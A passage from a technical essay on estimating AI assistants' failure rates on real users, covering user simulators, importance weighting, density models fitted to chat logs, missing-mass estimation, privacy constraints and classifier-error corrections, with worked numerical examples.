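Some newer simulators write private reasoning before each turn. The simulators of Naous, Boutilier and colleagues first write an assessment of the assistant's last reply, with a thought, a rating and a reaction, and then the user's message. The probability of the message is therefore an average over all the assessments the model might have written. The team reports a perplexity of 3.11 for the largest model, based on one sampled assessment per turn. A message's probability given one sampled assessment is correct on average, so a tester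 can use it in a weight without adding bias, but it adds noise because most assessments will not lead to that particular message.

If an API returns text but no log-probabilities, a tester can sample user turns from the model but can't calculate their probabilities. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues give perplexities for all their Gemma models but none for the prompted Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was the best of their simulators at criticising the assistant when real users did. The tester can still change the mix of users, because the probabilities of the turns then cancel in the importance ratio. However, the tester can't calculate the probability of a red-teaming conversation or the ratio for a turn whose wording has been steered, and can't measure the model's perplexity on held-out text.

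Counting categories can replace some of this. In the earlier example, the tester could have the simulator write 1,000 turns as a user without emotional dependence and count how many seek reassurance. If about 2% do, the share's relative standard error is about 22%. The share appears four times in the weight, so the weight's relative error is nearly 90%.

### Rare texts

A simulator's low perplexity is weak evidence that it assigns the right probability to rare histories. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 comes from a user in distress, and a simulator makes such conversations 100 times too rare but is otherwise perfect. Its KL divergence from p is then less than 0.004 nats per conversation. If each conversation has 100 user tokens, this divergence would raise the perplexity only from 5.60 to 5.6002. If the assistant failed only on distressed users, the failure rate estimated with this simulator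 would be 100 times too low.

To test how accurately models estimate the probabilities of rare texts, researchers need a language whose true probabilities they know. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) made one by training a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treating its output as the language. They trained new models on a million sequences from this language and compared the models' probabilities with the true ones on 500,000 further sequences.

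The new models gave most of these sequences too little probability. Some underestimation is inevitable, because the average of ln(p/p̂) over samples from p is the KL divergence, which is never negative. The error also grew as the sequences became rarer, which is more informative. Length may explain part of this trend, since long sequences tend to be less probable and have more tokens over which errors can add up.

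LeBrun and colleagues made up to 30 random edits to the test sequences, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. The model gave the edited sequences too much probability, which accounted for some of the missing probability. The rest had not gone to common sequences either. More training data reduced the error at first, but the error levelled off by the time the models had seen 30 million sequences.

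Whether the resulting bias raises or lowers a failure-rate estimate would depend on what the failing histories look like. Unusual but genuine messages would get too little weight, so failures on them would seem rarer than they are, while nonsense strings like those automated attacks can produce would get too much weight.

The experiment used single sequences of at most 128 tokens and models that are small by current standards. But the task was easy, because the GPT-2 models tested had the same architecture as the model that defined the language. LeBrun and colleagues acknowledge that real language is probably more structured than their artificial language, and their models did worse on the more predictable versions of the artificial language.

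*Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) reports a similar result for a small transformer trained on 100 million tokens from an artificial language in which each word depends only on the two before it. The model put probability on words that can never occur in the given context, and its predictions were worse when many different words could come next. Many different words could also come next in a user's opening message, which is where UserLM-8b had its largest lead over the other simulators in perplexity. By contrast, LeBrun and colleagues found smaller errors for less predictable languages. The results may be compatible, since LeBrun and colleagues compared whole languages and the newer experiment compares contexts within one.

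### Simulated users next to real ones

Researchers can check whether simulators show particular kinds of behaviour as often as real users do, even though there is no true density to compare with. Several did so in 2026.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. They then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators, using the same agent. An index from 0 to 100 measured similarity to people in style, information sharing, requests for clarification, reactions to errors, task outcomes and ratings of the agent. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The best simulator, a prompted DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and UserLM-8b scored 62.0.

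Most of the general-purpose models were easier customers than people. Only 1% of GPT-4o's turns were short, compared with 29% of the human turns, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, so a tester who used only the easiest simulator would have estimated the failure rate at 22.2% instead of 36.4%, about two-fifths too low. That error would be modest for a rare event, but these failures are common, and the study doesn't show how large the error would be for a failure that occurs only with an unusual customer. The human participants were also playing a role, so they may have differed from customers with a real flight to change.

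Prompting for more human behaviour did not fix the problem. Zhou and colleagues used their findings to rewrite GPT-5-mini's prompt and tested it on 50 tasks. Some features moved closer to those of people, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gap on τ-bench, with success rates of 82.4% to 84.4% when three frontier models played the user and 63.6% when people did. Simulators trained for the purpose came within about ten percentage points of the human figure. However, Phan and colleagues name GPT-5.5 as the agent, while Zhou and colleagues obtained the same human figure with GPT-5.2. If the human result comes from the earlier study, some of the gap is due to the stronger agent.

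In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared real and simulated users in coding and writing, using 5,000 WildChat conversations for each. They gave the goal of every real conversation to each of 24 simulators, had a language model describe how the real or simulated user behaved, and sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters. They compared how often real and simulated users fell into each cluster using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence.

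Two sets of real users differed from each other by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. The simulators closest to real users were Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding, which differed from them by 0.246, and UserLM-8b on writing, which differed by 0.411. A simple classifier distinguished real from simulated behaviour with 91% to 99.6% accuracy, depending on the simulator. On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely produced the terse, businesslike messages that real users write, and it added greetings and thanks that they leave out.

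UserLM-8b also did well in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026), which compared seven simulators with about 1,000 real conversations from 16 domains and labelled each user turn by the kind of feedback it gave the assistant. UserLM-8b's distribution of labels differed from that of real users by 6.7 percentage points in total variation (the share of labels that would have to change to make the two match), compared with 25 to 45 points for the prompted models.

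Part of this success is probably due to the test data, because both studies used WildChat, which includes the conversations UserLM-8b was trained on. It sometimes introduced itself as a customer-service agent in the τ-bench tasks, which are less like its training data and require the simulator to follow detailed instructions. Liu, Yun and colleagues also applied the 25-word limit on turns, and UserLM-8b wrote an average of 90 words per conversation, compared with 150 for real users. It failed to reproduce how the frequency of sadness varies between domains, such as song-writing and thinking up brand names. That would matter to a tester who wanted to estimate the failure rate for emotionally dependent users.

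All these comparisons test simulators as samplers. A simulator could show each kind of behaviour at the right rate and still give the wrong probability for a particular conversation, and one with low perplexity could leave out a rare kind of user. Two measures of realism in *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) also rank methods differently. One is how closely simulated users resemble people, and the other is whether the assistant succeeds as often with them as it does with people. In the experiments of Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, adding private assessments lowered the largest model's perplexity from 3.30 to 3.11, but its text matched human statistics slightly less well.

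The latest training methods may widen the gap between sampler and density. Phan and colleagues first train a simulator on real user turns, then use reinforcement learning to reward high-scoring output. One of the rewards is for 13 difficult behaviours, such as changing the requirements partway through or refusing to clarify. Their 9-billion-parameter model, MIMESIS, beat frontier models on four benchmarks of user simulation. But rewards like these push probability towards high-scoring output and don't require the simulator to produce each behaviour as often as real users do.

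Combining simulators can help with both problems. Mehri and colleagues chose at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation, and the divergence on coding fell to 0.226, lower than for either model alone. The density of such a mixture is the average of the two models' probabilities for the whole history. Its logarithm is therefore at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, below the higher of the two models' log-probabilities. This is a small difference, since two simulators can disagree by 39 nats over 100 tokens. The tester needs log-probabilities from both models to calculate the mixture's density.

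## Density models fitted to logged conversations

A company can fit the target density p̂ to its own logs of what users wrote, without needing a simulator. Some candidate models assign a probability to the whole history, and others only to a feature of it, such as its topic or word counts.

### Raw frequencies

The *empirical distribution* gives each of the N logged histories a probability of 1/N and every other history a probability of zero. A logged history then has the weight (1/N)/q(h). This works if the tester picks all the test histories from the log. But a history written by a red-teamer or a generator is almost never in the log, so its weight is almost always zero. If none of the failing histories are in the log, the estimated failure rate is zero, no matter how many failures the tester found.

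Even for a logged history, 1/N can be far from the deployment probability. If one conversation in ten million is of a particular kind, a log of a million has about a 10% chance of containing one. If it does, the empirical distribution gives that kind ten times its true probability.

The probability of everything outside the log is called the *missing mass*. According to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023), the problem of estimating it goes back to Alan Turing and Irving Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. The Good–Turing estimate is very simple:

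missing mass ≈ (number of items that occur exactly once) / (number of items in the sample).

This is because an item removed at random from the sample is missing from the rest only if it occurred once. The share of items that occurred once therefore equals, on average, the probability that a new draw does not appear in a sample one item smaller.

Almost every long conversation occurs only once. If 980,000 conversations in a log of a million are unique, an estimated 98% of future conversations will not match any in the log. The other 2% will mostly be greetings and templates.

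Short prompts are nearly as varied, even when a match is defined loosely. *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* (LMArena, April 2025) covers 355,575 comparisons that visitors to LMArena's website made between pairs of models. It counts two prompts as duplicates if their *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 75% of each day's prompts had no duplicate from an earlier day, and this share levelled off at 70–80% as the archive grew. Versions of "hi" made up 2.1% of the data.

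Good–Turing estimation assumes independent draws, but logged conversations are often not independent. Many of LMArena's duplicates came from one person sending the same prompt several times on the same day. These repeats reduce the number of items that appear only once, which makes the log look more complete than it is. Removing duplicates, as Naous, Laban and colleagues did before training UserLM-8b, makes the log look less complete than it is. Nearly every item then appears only once because of the cleaning, so the estimate no longer describes the users.

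The estimate also gives only a total. A tester needs the probability of a particular unseen history, and the singletons don't show how to divide the 98% among them. *The Missing Mass Problem* (2011) says that density estimation unavoidably requires giving some probability to unobserved regions. The oldest method, Laplace's, adds one to every count. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, so adding one to each would give nearly all the probability to gibberish. A useful density has to give more probability to unseen histories that resemble the logged ones.

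### Counts over clusters

One way to fit a density model is to sort the logged histories into cells, such as topics or clusters of similar texts, and count the histories in each cell. If N_c of the N logged histories fall in cell c, the cell's estimated deployment probability is p̂(c) = N_c/N. Each test history in the cell then has the weight p̂(c)/q(c), where q(c) is the cell's share of the test histories.

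Grangier, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Adaptive Pretrained Language Models via Clustered Importance Sampling*, used such weights to choose training data. They cut a web corpus of over 30 trillion tokens into windows of 1,024 tokens, computed an embedding for each window, and grouped the windows in a tree with 64 branches at each of four levels, which gave 64, 4,096, about 260,000 and about 16.7 million clusters. They counted how often each cluster occurred in a small specialist dataset and sampled the web text in those proportions. With about 260,000 clusters, a model trained on text chosen to match a programming question-and-answer site had a perplexity of 10.50 on that site's text, against 15.45 for a model trained on the unweighted corpus.

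Conversation logs are much smaller than web corpora. Williams and colleagues analysed 1.3 million conversations. A log of that size would average 317 conversations per cell with 4,096 cells, and five per cell with 260,000 cells. With 16.7 million cells, more than nine in ten would be empty.

Good–Turing is more useful here, since cells recur. It estimates the missing mass, the share of traffic that will fall into cells that are still empty, by dividing the number of singletons (cells with one conversation) by the total number of conversations. But the estimate is unstable in small samples. In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) sort 15 answers from a language model into six meanings, three of which occur once. The estimated missing mass is 3/15, or 0.20, close to the 0.21 in their set-up, but one more or one fewer singleton would have changed the estimate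 by 0.07. They propose a correction that pulls the estimate towards 0.5 when singletons dominate. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator of the missing mass is consistent for every distribution, so no correction can work in every case.

### When cell weights give the right answer

Correct cell shares are not enough. Let f_p(c) be the failure rate in cell c in real use, and f_q(c) the failure rate among the test histories in that cell. The true rate and the limit of the weighted estimate are

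μ = Σ p(c) f_p(c) and μ̂ = Σ p(c) f_q(c).

The estimate is sure to be right only if, in every cell c that real users reach, failures are as frequent under the proposal as in real use (f_q(c) = f_p(c)). Otherwise, it is right only if errors in different cells happen to cancel.

Grangier and colleagues make the stronger assumption that text within a cluster has the same distribution in both datasets. If this assumption fails, their training data is slightly worse, but a tester's estimate can be off by several orders of magnitude because the tester has deliberately searched for failures.

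Suppose a cell of conversations about relationships makes up 10% of traffic. In one in 1,000 of these conversations, the user asks the assistant to replace their friends. The assistant fails on 10% of those requests and on nothing else in the cell. The cell's failure rate in real use is 10⁻⁴, so it contributes 0.1 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁵ to μ.

A tester now runs 10,000 tests and takes half of them from this cell. An automated search for failures has filled a tenth of those 5,000 histories with users who want to replace their friends. The test histories in the cell fail at a rate of 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻², which gives 50 failures. Each has a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the cell's estimated contribution is

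50 × 0.2 / 10,000 = 10⁻³.

This estimate is 100 times too high, even though the cell's share of traffic is exactly right. More tests would reduce the standard error, which is already only about 14%, but would not correct the bias.

The mistake is to leave out a second ratio, r(h) = p(h | c)/q(h | c), which compares how common a history is within the cell in real use and in the tests. Its average over the tests in the cell is 1. Including it would correct the estimate, so the error from omitting it is

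f_q(c) − f_p(c) = −Cov(r, f),

where the covariance is over test histories in the cell. In the example, r is 0.01 for users who want to replace their friends and 1.11 for everyone else. A search for failures nearly always makes r low where f is high, which pushes the estimate up. A simulator that plays easy customers does the reverse and makes it too low.

Splitting the cell solves the problem if the tester knows where to split. Users who want to replace their friends account for 1 in 10,000 conversations and 5% of the tests, so their weight is 0.002 and the estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 10⁻⁵. But the tester then needs to know the frequency of conversations that occur only 100 times in a log of a million. If a labelling model also flags 0.1% of the other conversations by mistake, it flags about 1,100 in total, and the estimate is 11 times the correct value.

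The tester can expose the error with little compute by running the assistant on 1,000 ordinary logged conversations drawn from the cell. If ordinary conversations failed as often as the searched-out ones, about ten would fail. At the true rate, the expected number is 0.1, so the tester would most likely see no failures and know that the weights are wrong. However, this check doesn't give the correct rate, because with no failures in 1,000, the upper 95% limit on the cell's rate is about 0.3%, which is 30 times the true rate.

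Topics are probably too coarse to isolate many failures. Any sensible clustering by topic would put Angell and colleagues' two questions about belittling someone because of their gender in the same cell, although their failure probabilities differed by a factor of about 300 million.

### Word counts

A finer feature is the set of words a history contains. Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, introduced a fast version for choosing training data. They list every word and every pair of adjacent words in a text, use a hash function to assign each entry to one of 10,000 buckets, and count the entries in each bucket. The model then treats the entries as independent draws:

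P(z) = Πⱼ γⱼ^(zⱼ),

where zⱼ is the count in bucket j and γⱼ is that bucket's share of all entries in the data. *Investigating the Impact of Data Selection Strategies on Language Model Performance* (2025) gives a small example. "I love Montreal" yields five entries: three words and two pairs. If they fall into buckets 0, 2, 3, 4 and 4, the probability is γ₀ · γ₂ · γ₃ · γ₄². For the weight, the tester computes this once with bucket shares from the log and once with shares from the test histories, and divides.

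Xie and colleagues' method took only 4.5 hours to select 100 million documents from a corpus of 1.6 billion. Models trained on text selected this way averaged 83.8 on eight classification tasks, compared with 82.6 for models trained on randomly selected text. They chose word counts because estimating weights on raw text is often, in their words, "statistically intractable".

The model has a serious flaw as a source of weights for failure rates because it treats the words in a conversation as independent. Suppose "lonely" is ten times as common in the test histories as in the log. Each use of the word multiplies a conversation's weight by 0.1, so six uses cut the weight by a factor of a million. But someone who writes "lonely" once is likely to write it again, and the later uses provide little new evidence about where the conversation came from. The right factor for all six uses together may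 be closer to 0.1. Counting pairs such as "feel lonely" adds the same evidence again. These errors are largest for long conversations on a single theme, which are often the ones a tester cares about.

The within-cell condition still applies, and a cell is now the set of all texts with the same bucket counts. "I told him not to leave" and "I told him to leave, not …" can have very similar counts but call for opposite advice.

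Xie and colleagues also tried a classifier, which estimates the ratio without estimating either density. A tester would train it to distinguish logged histories from test histories, using equal numbers of each. If it gives a history a probability s of coming from the log, the weight is s/(1 − s). In their experiments, classifiers did slightly worse than counting, with average scores of about 83.2. Test histories found by search are easy to recognise, so a classifier can separate the two sets almost perfectly even when no data show whether a test history is a thousand or a million times rarer in real use.

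### Smooth densities over embeddings

With embeddings, the tester can estimate a density without dividing histories into cells. A *kernel density estimate* places a small bell-shaped curve on the embedding of each logged history, and the density at any point is the average height of all the curves there. The tester fits one density to the log and another to the test histories, and a history's weight is the first density divided by the second at its embedding. A history that isn't in the log still gets a high log density if many logged histories have a similar meaning.

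The tester chooses the width of the curves, and this choice matters most for unusual histories. Suppose the nearest logged history is five widths away from a test history. If the tester makes all the curves 25% wider, the distance becomes four widths, and the logged curve's height at the test history, relative to its peak, rises by a factor of e^4.5, or about 90. Widening the curves also lowers their peaks, but this effect cancels if both densities use the same width, so the weight also rises by a factor of roughly 90.

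The validity condition now applies to neighbourhoods instead of cells. Two histories with almost the same embedding get almost the same weight, so the assistant's failure rate must not depend on differences that the embedding misses. Angell and colleagues' rewordings are a reason for caution here too. Long histories add to the problem, because embedding models can give high similarity scores to dissimilar documents, especially long ones (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *DP-RFT*).

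### Whole transcripts and the old assistant

A language model trained on entire logged conversations assigns a probability to the text itself, so the within-cell condition is no longer needed. The tester multiplies the model's probabilities for every token, whoever wrote it, and divides the product by the proposal's probability for the same text.

Xu and colleagues counted an average of 2,799 tokens per conversation in WildChat. An open-weight 3-billion-parameter model not trained on these conversations had a perplexity of 4.04 on them. That is 1.40 nats per token, or about 3,900 nats for an average conversation. A 1% error in this total would change the weight by a factor of about 10¹⁷.

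Xu and colleagues attribute the low perplexity to the model-written text in the conversations. The overall perplexity is therefore a poor guide to how well the model predicts users. If a tenth of the tokens came from users and the model had a perplexity of 26 on them, a perplexity of 3.3 on the assistant's tokens would bring the overall figure down to 4.04.

The assistant's text causes a more fundamental problem when the tester wants the failure rate of a new model. The logs contain replies from the old one. If the new assistant writes its own replies in the test, the correct weight has only user factors:

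Πₜ p(uₜ | past) / q(uₜ | past).

A density over whole transcripts multiplies this by an extra factor for every earlier reply:

Πₜ p_old(aₜ | past) / p_new(aₜ | past).

The weighted average then converges to the rate at which the new assistant would fail if it took over conversations the old one had conducted. Even if the new assistant is less inclined to encourage dependence, those histories still contain the old assistant's encouragement.

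The extra factors also make the weights too uneven to be useful. Suppose the two assistants differ by an average of 0.1 nats per token, which is a small difference in style. Over three replies of 300 tokens each, the log of the extra factor averages −90 nats, so a typical weight shrinks by a factor of about 10³⁹. The estimate then depends mostly on a few conversations in which the new assistant's replies happen to resemble the old one's. A tester who is content with the old assistant's replies would do better to resample logged prefixes, which needs no density.

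A model that predicts each user turn from the conversation so far, like the simulators in the previous section, avoids the extra factors. The tester fits p(uₜ | past) to the old logs and applies it to conversations with the new assistant. This is valid only if the probability of the user's next message, given the conversation so far, doesn't depend on which assistant wrote the replies.

Hidden traits don't necessarily break this assumption. What a user writes next depends on their trait z, which the conversation reveals only in part:

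p(z | past) ∝ p(z) · Πₛ p(uₛ | z, past), over the earlier user turns s.

The assistant's factors are the same for every z, so they cancel. If the mix of users stays the same and people react only to the text, what the model learned from the old logs carries over to the new assistant.

But a new assistant can change the mix. LMArena found that fewer prompts than usual were new in the week of 8 August 2024, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o and many people sent stock questions such as how many r's there are in "strawberry". That effect may fade in days. More slowly, an assistant can also make users emotionally dependent. In the earlier example, 1% of users were emotionally dependent and accounted for 99% of the failures. If a warmer assistant raised that share to 2% over several months, the failure rate would nearly double, even if dependent users wrote exactly as before.

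People may also react to things outside the text, such as a model's name or its reputation for accuracy. Even if the assumption holds, the old logs contain few examples of how users answer replies the old assistant rarely wrote, so the fitted model has to extrapolate in exactly the conversations where the new assistant behaves differently.

### Conversations that never reach the log

All these densities describe the logged traffic, which can differ from the traffic that matters. If a share m of real use is missing from the log, the true rate is

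μ = (1 − m) · μ_log + m · μ_missing.

If 20% of use is missing from the log and fails 50 times as often as the rest, the overall failure rate μ is 10.8 times the logged rate μ_log. Good–Turing can't detect the missing use, because it estimates what further draws from the same log would contain, and a rule that excludes some conversations from the log would exclude them from those draws too.

The exclusions listed by Williams and colleagues would leave several gaps in a density model's training data. People may well opt out of data use or choose Temporary Chat when a subject is sensitive, which would remove distressed users more often than others. Enterprise and API customers often add their own instructions and documents, which would also be missing. Conversations with attachments have long histories containing text the user didn't write, and a model trained without these conversations has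 no basis for scoring such histories. Williams and colleagues also note that changes in privacy rules may alter which data are available from one deployment to the next.

Logged data may also lack links between sessions. An automatic process removed account-linked identifiers from the conversations before Williams and colleagues analyzed them. If nothing else connects a person's sessions, a density fitted to such data treats each conversation as independent. It can't capture that someone who sought reassurance on Monday is likely to return on Tuesday, or how often a particular memory note appears at the start of a history.

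People outside an AI company usually have no access to its production logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested WildChat as a substitute and found it informative about production failure rates, though less so for tasks where the assistant uses tools. WildChat's conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024. About 67% of the sample had two user turns or fewer, and 3% consisted of a single greeting, so a tester studying failures after four requests for reassurance would have little data for fitting a density model.

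WildChat's users also agreed to publication in return for free access. *ShareChat* (2025) describes the "observer bias" that arises when people consent to sharing their data before or during a conversation. They may leave out what they would tell an assistant in private, and smoothing cannot recover it.

### What privacy rules do to the tail

Even inside a company, rules may forbid staff or models to read raw conversations. The usual formal remedy is *differential privacy*. A fitting procedure is differentially private if adding or removing any one text changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. Smaller values of ε mean stronger privacy. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, so a history that only one person wrote can have little influence on the fitted density. This limit is intentional, but it conflicts with estimating the probability of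 rare histories.

In *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2026), each user's device computes an embedding of the user's text, reduces it to 20 numbers by default, and finds which cell of a random grid it falls into. A random subset of devices report their cells in encrypted form. A server drops every cell with too few reports and obtains a noisy average embedding for each remaining cell, which another model turns back into text. The released cell counts could serve as p̂(c), but the tail of the distribution would be lost because every dropped cell would have a probability of zero.

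If half the devices report and the threshold is 50 reports, a kind of message that fewer than about 100 people sent will usually be missing from the output. In a log of a million texts, that means any kind rarer than 1 in 10,000, which is about the share of users who wanted to replace their friends in the example above. Bao and colleagues regard this as a benefit, and they add a further guarantee, "semantic support protection", that the output is unlikely to come close to any infrequent text.

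Clio is a less formal way to get cell counts. This Anthropic tool summarises and clusters conversations to show how people use the company's models, and it relies on several layers of filtering and auditing. Bao and colleagues point out that it has no worst-case guarantee and is therefore open to attack.

Xu and colleagues train a language model to generate whole synthetic conversations without showing it the private ones. For each conversation the model generates, a procedure inside the private boundary computes its average similarity to all the real ones and adds noise. This noisy score is the training reward. They then measured a distance between the embeddings of the synthetic conversations and those of real conversations from WildChat. It was 1.06 before training and 0.71 after training at ε = 1, compared with 0.07 between two sets of real conversations.

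Privacy noise explains little of this gap, because the distance was 0.74 even without noise. The reward is a more likely cause. A conversation scores well if it resembles the average real conversation, so the reward doesn't encourage the model to write conversations that resemble only a few real ones. The synthetic conversations had an average similarity of 0.30 to the real ones, slightly more than the real ones had to each other (0.28), as expected if the model favours the centre of the distribution. An older method, which counts how many real conversations are closest to each synthetic one, got a distance of 0.38 at ε = 1. It covers more of the distribution, but its distance is still far from 0.07.

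Differential privacy reduces accuracy less if the model can be trained on the logs. Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, on 2,000 WildChat conversations. It predicted 51.0% of next tokens correctly without a privacy guarantee and 47.1% at ε = 1. A model trained this way can score any history, so a tester could use it as p̂. But average accuracy, like perplexity, says little about how well the model predicts rare users' messages, and the guarantee restricts the influence of those messages most.

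## Models that combine user traits with behaviour

The third candidate for p̂ splits a history's probability into how common each kind of user is and how that kind of user behaves:

p̂(h) = Σ p̂(z) · p̂(h | z), summed over all traits z.

The variable z can be a single trait or a combination, such as being under 25, a student and emotionally dependent on the assistant. If the tester changes only the mix of users, the behaviour factors cancel and the weight is p̂(z)/q(z). The tester then has to estimate only a few frequencies, instead of log-probabilities of tens or hundreds of nats, and outsiders can check those frequencies against other studies.

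Write f̂(z) for the share of simulated users with trait z on whom the assistant fails. The weighted average converges on

μ̂ = Σ p̂(z) · f̂(z).

This is guaranteed to equal μ only if the frequencies of both single traits and combinations of traits are right, and if the assistant fails as often on simulated users with each trait as on real users with that trait.

### Surveys and usage studies

A survey can measure traits that no log records, such as whether someone lives alone, but measuring rare traits requires very large samples. If 0.1% of users have a trait, a survey of 1,252 people will include one or two people with it on average, and more than a quarter of such surveys will include none. Reducing the relative error to 10% takes about 100,000 respondents.

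For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to share their complete ChatGPT histories, 202,590 conversations in total, and to state their age and gender. The data link each person's traits to their behaviour, which published usage figures rarely do. However, the participants came from Clickworker, a site for paid online micro-tasks, and two-thirds were men. The researchers say their figures don't describe national populations.

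OpenAI's own study, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), has nearly the opposite strengths. According to Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, it samples from a base of about 700 million weekly users, but it infers demographic traits from names and gives outsiders only summary statistics. A tester can therefore use its published frequencies but can't compute one for a new combination of traits. Work made up 27% of use in OpenAI's global data but 18.5% of the Indian participants' conversations, probably because the Indian sample was younger and included more students.

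Clio, Anthropic's tool for clustering conversations, counts topics instead of people and arranges the topics in a hierarchy. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) tested it on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics. It assigned 94% to the right top-level category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

An accuracy of 94% is good enough for common topics but not for rare ones. If there are 20 categories and the misassigned 6% of conversations are spread evenly over the wrong ones, each category gains about 0.3% of all conversations, so a category with a true share of 0.1% appears about four times as large. Clio's privacy rules cause the opposite error, undercounting rare topics, because they discard any cluster with too few accounts or conversations. A conversation's topic also may not reveal the user's traits, since someone who is emotionally dependent on an assistant may mostly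 ask it about spreadsheets.

Public logs are also an unreliable source of frequencies. *How people use ChatGPT*, a draft on Garimella's website, reports that WildChat overstates programming by a factor of four to seven relative to a broader sample. If a tester took the share of programmers from WildChat, every weight for that group would be wrong by a similar factor.

### Classifier errors and rare traits

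For a trait such as emotional dependence, a company would probably run a classifier on its logs. Suppose 0.1% of users have the trait. The classifier detects 90% of them (its *sensitivity*) and correctly clears 99% of everyone else (its *specificity*). The share of users it flags is

0.001 · 0.9 + 0.999 · 0.01 = 0.0109, or 1.09%.

This is 11 times the true share. If nearly all the assistant's failures involve these users, a tester who uses 1.09% as p̂(z) will overestimate the failure rate by the same factor.

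False positives distort estimates of rare traits far more than missed cases do. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest measures the share of views that go to forbidden content. They calculate that if 0.1% of content is forbidden, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. Missing a tenth of the real cases lowers the estimate by only a tenth.

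OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of emotional dependence may have this problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the task to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones, but it doesn't report sensitivity or specificity. If 0.15% were a raw count from a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, the true share would be 0.06%.

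The usual correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It solves the equation above for the true share:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

In the example this gives (0.01089 − 0.01)/(0.9 − 0.01) = 0.001, which is the true share. But the numerator is a small difference between two larger numbers, so it is very sensitive to the assumed false-positive rate. If the tester assumes 1% and the real rate is 1.1%, the corrected share is 0.21%, about twice the true share. If the real rate is 0.9%, the corrected share is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to an AI judge, sets negative values to zero. In a failure-rate estimate, doing so would remove the group of users.

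*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when its denominator is small, which happens when the classifier flags people with and without the trait at similar rates. And it fails if a classifier flags nothing, as *Catching One in Five* (2026) found with an automated check on customer-service agents, because reweighting cannot recover the true share from a count of zero.

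Estimating the false-positive rate precisely enough takes a lot of hand-labelling. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of the corrected estimate when people label a random subset of the cases. By their formula, a 10% relative error in the example requires about 1.25 million hand-labelled users, even if the classifier has processed everyone else. Counting the trait among 100,000 hand-labelled users, without the classifier, would give the same relative error.

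Chen and colleagues favour methods that start from the hand-labelled share and use the classifier only to adjust for chance differences between the labelled users and the rest. In the example, the best-tuned version would need about 93,000 labels. A classifier with a 1% false-positive rate therefore saves very little labelling when the labelled users are a random sample.

The classifier reduces the labelling work much more if people label mainly the users it flags. In the example, about 8% of flagged users have the trait, so labelling 1,100 of them is enough to estimate the number of detected cases to within about 10%. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which measures how often police crash reports mention pregnancy, similarly applies the correction only within a preselected group of reports, where positives are about a thousand times as common. The tester still has to allow for the tenth of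 cases the classifier missed, but a small error in that fraction has little effect on the total.

Pinterest's system uses importance sampling to estimate prevalence. It selects content for labelling with a probability that increases with the number of views and with a model's risk score, then divides by that probability in the estimate. There is no sharp cut-off, so even content with a low score has some chance of selection.

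A classifier's error rates can also vary between users. If a tester measures sensitivity on textbook cases of emotional dependence, the classifier will probably do worse on people who show it subtly. Dobi and colleagues therefore estimate error rates on a subsample drawn the same way as the main sample.

Errors also accumulate if the classifier labels single conversations but the tester counts users. Suppose it wrongly flags one ordinary conversation in 1,000, and a single flag counts a user as dependent. The median participant in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study had 60 conversations and would have a 5.8% chance of a false flag. Someone with 193 conversations, the study's 75th percentile, would have a 17.6% chance. Frequent users would look dependent more often simply because the classifier had more chances to misclassify them.

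Labelling errors also affect estimates for common categories. The same study used a model to label conversations as "expressing" when people shared emotions, statements or reflections. On 194 conversations with human labels, the model found 78% of the real cases, but only 35% of the conversations it put in this category belonged there. By the end of the study, it assigned about a fifth of all conversations to the category. If the same error rates applied throughout, the true share would be 0.2 · 0.35/0.78, or about 9%.

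### Why single frequencies don't give combinations

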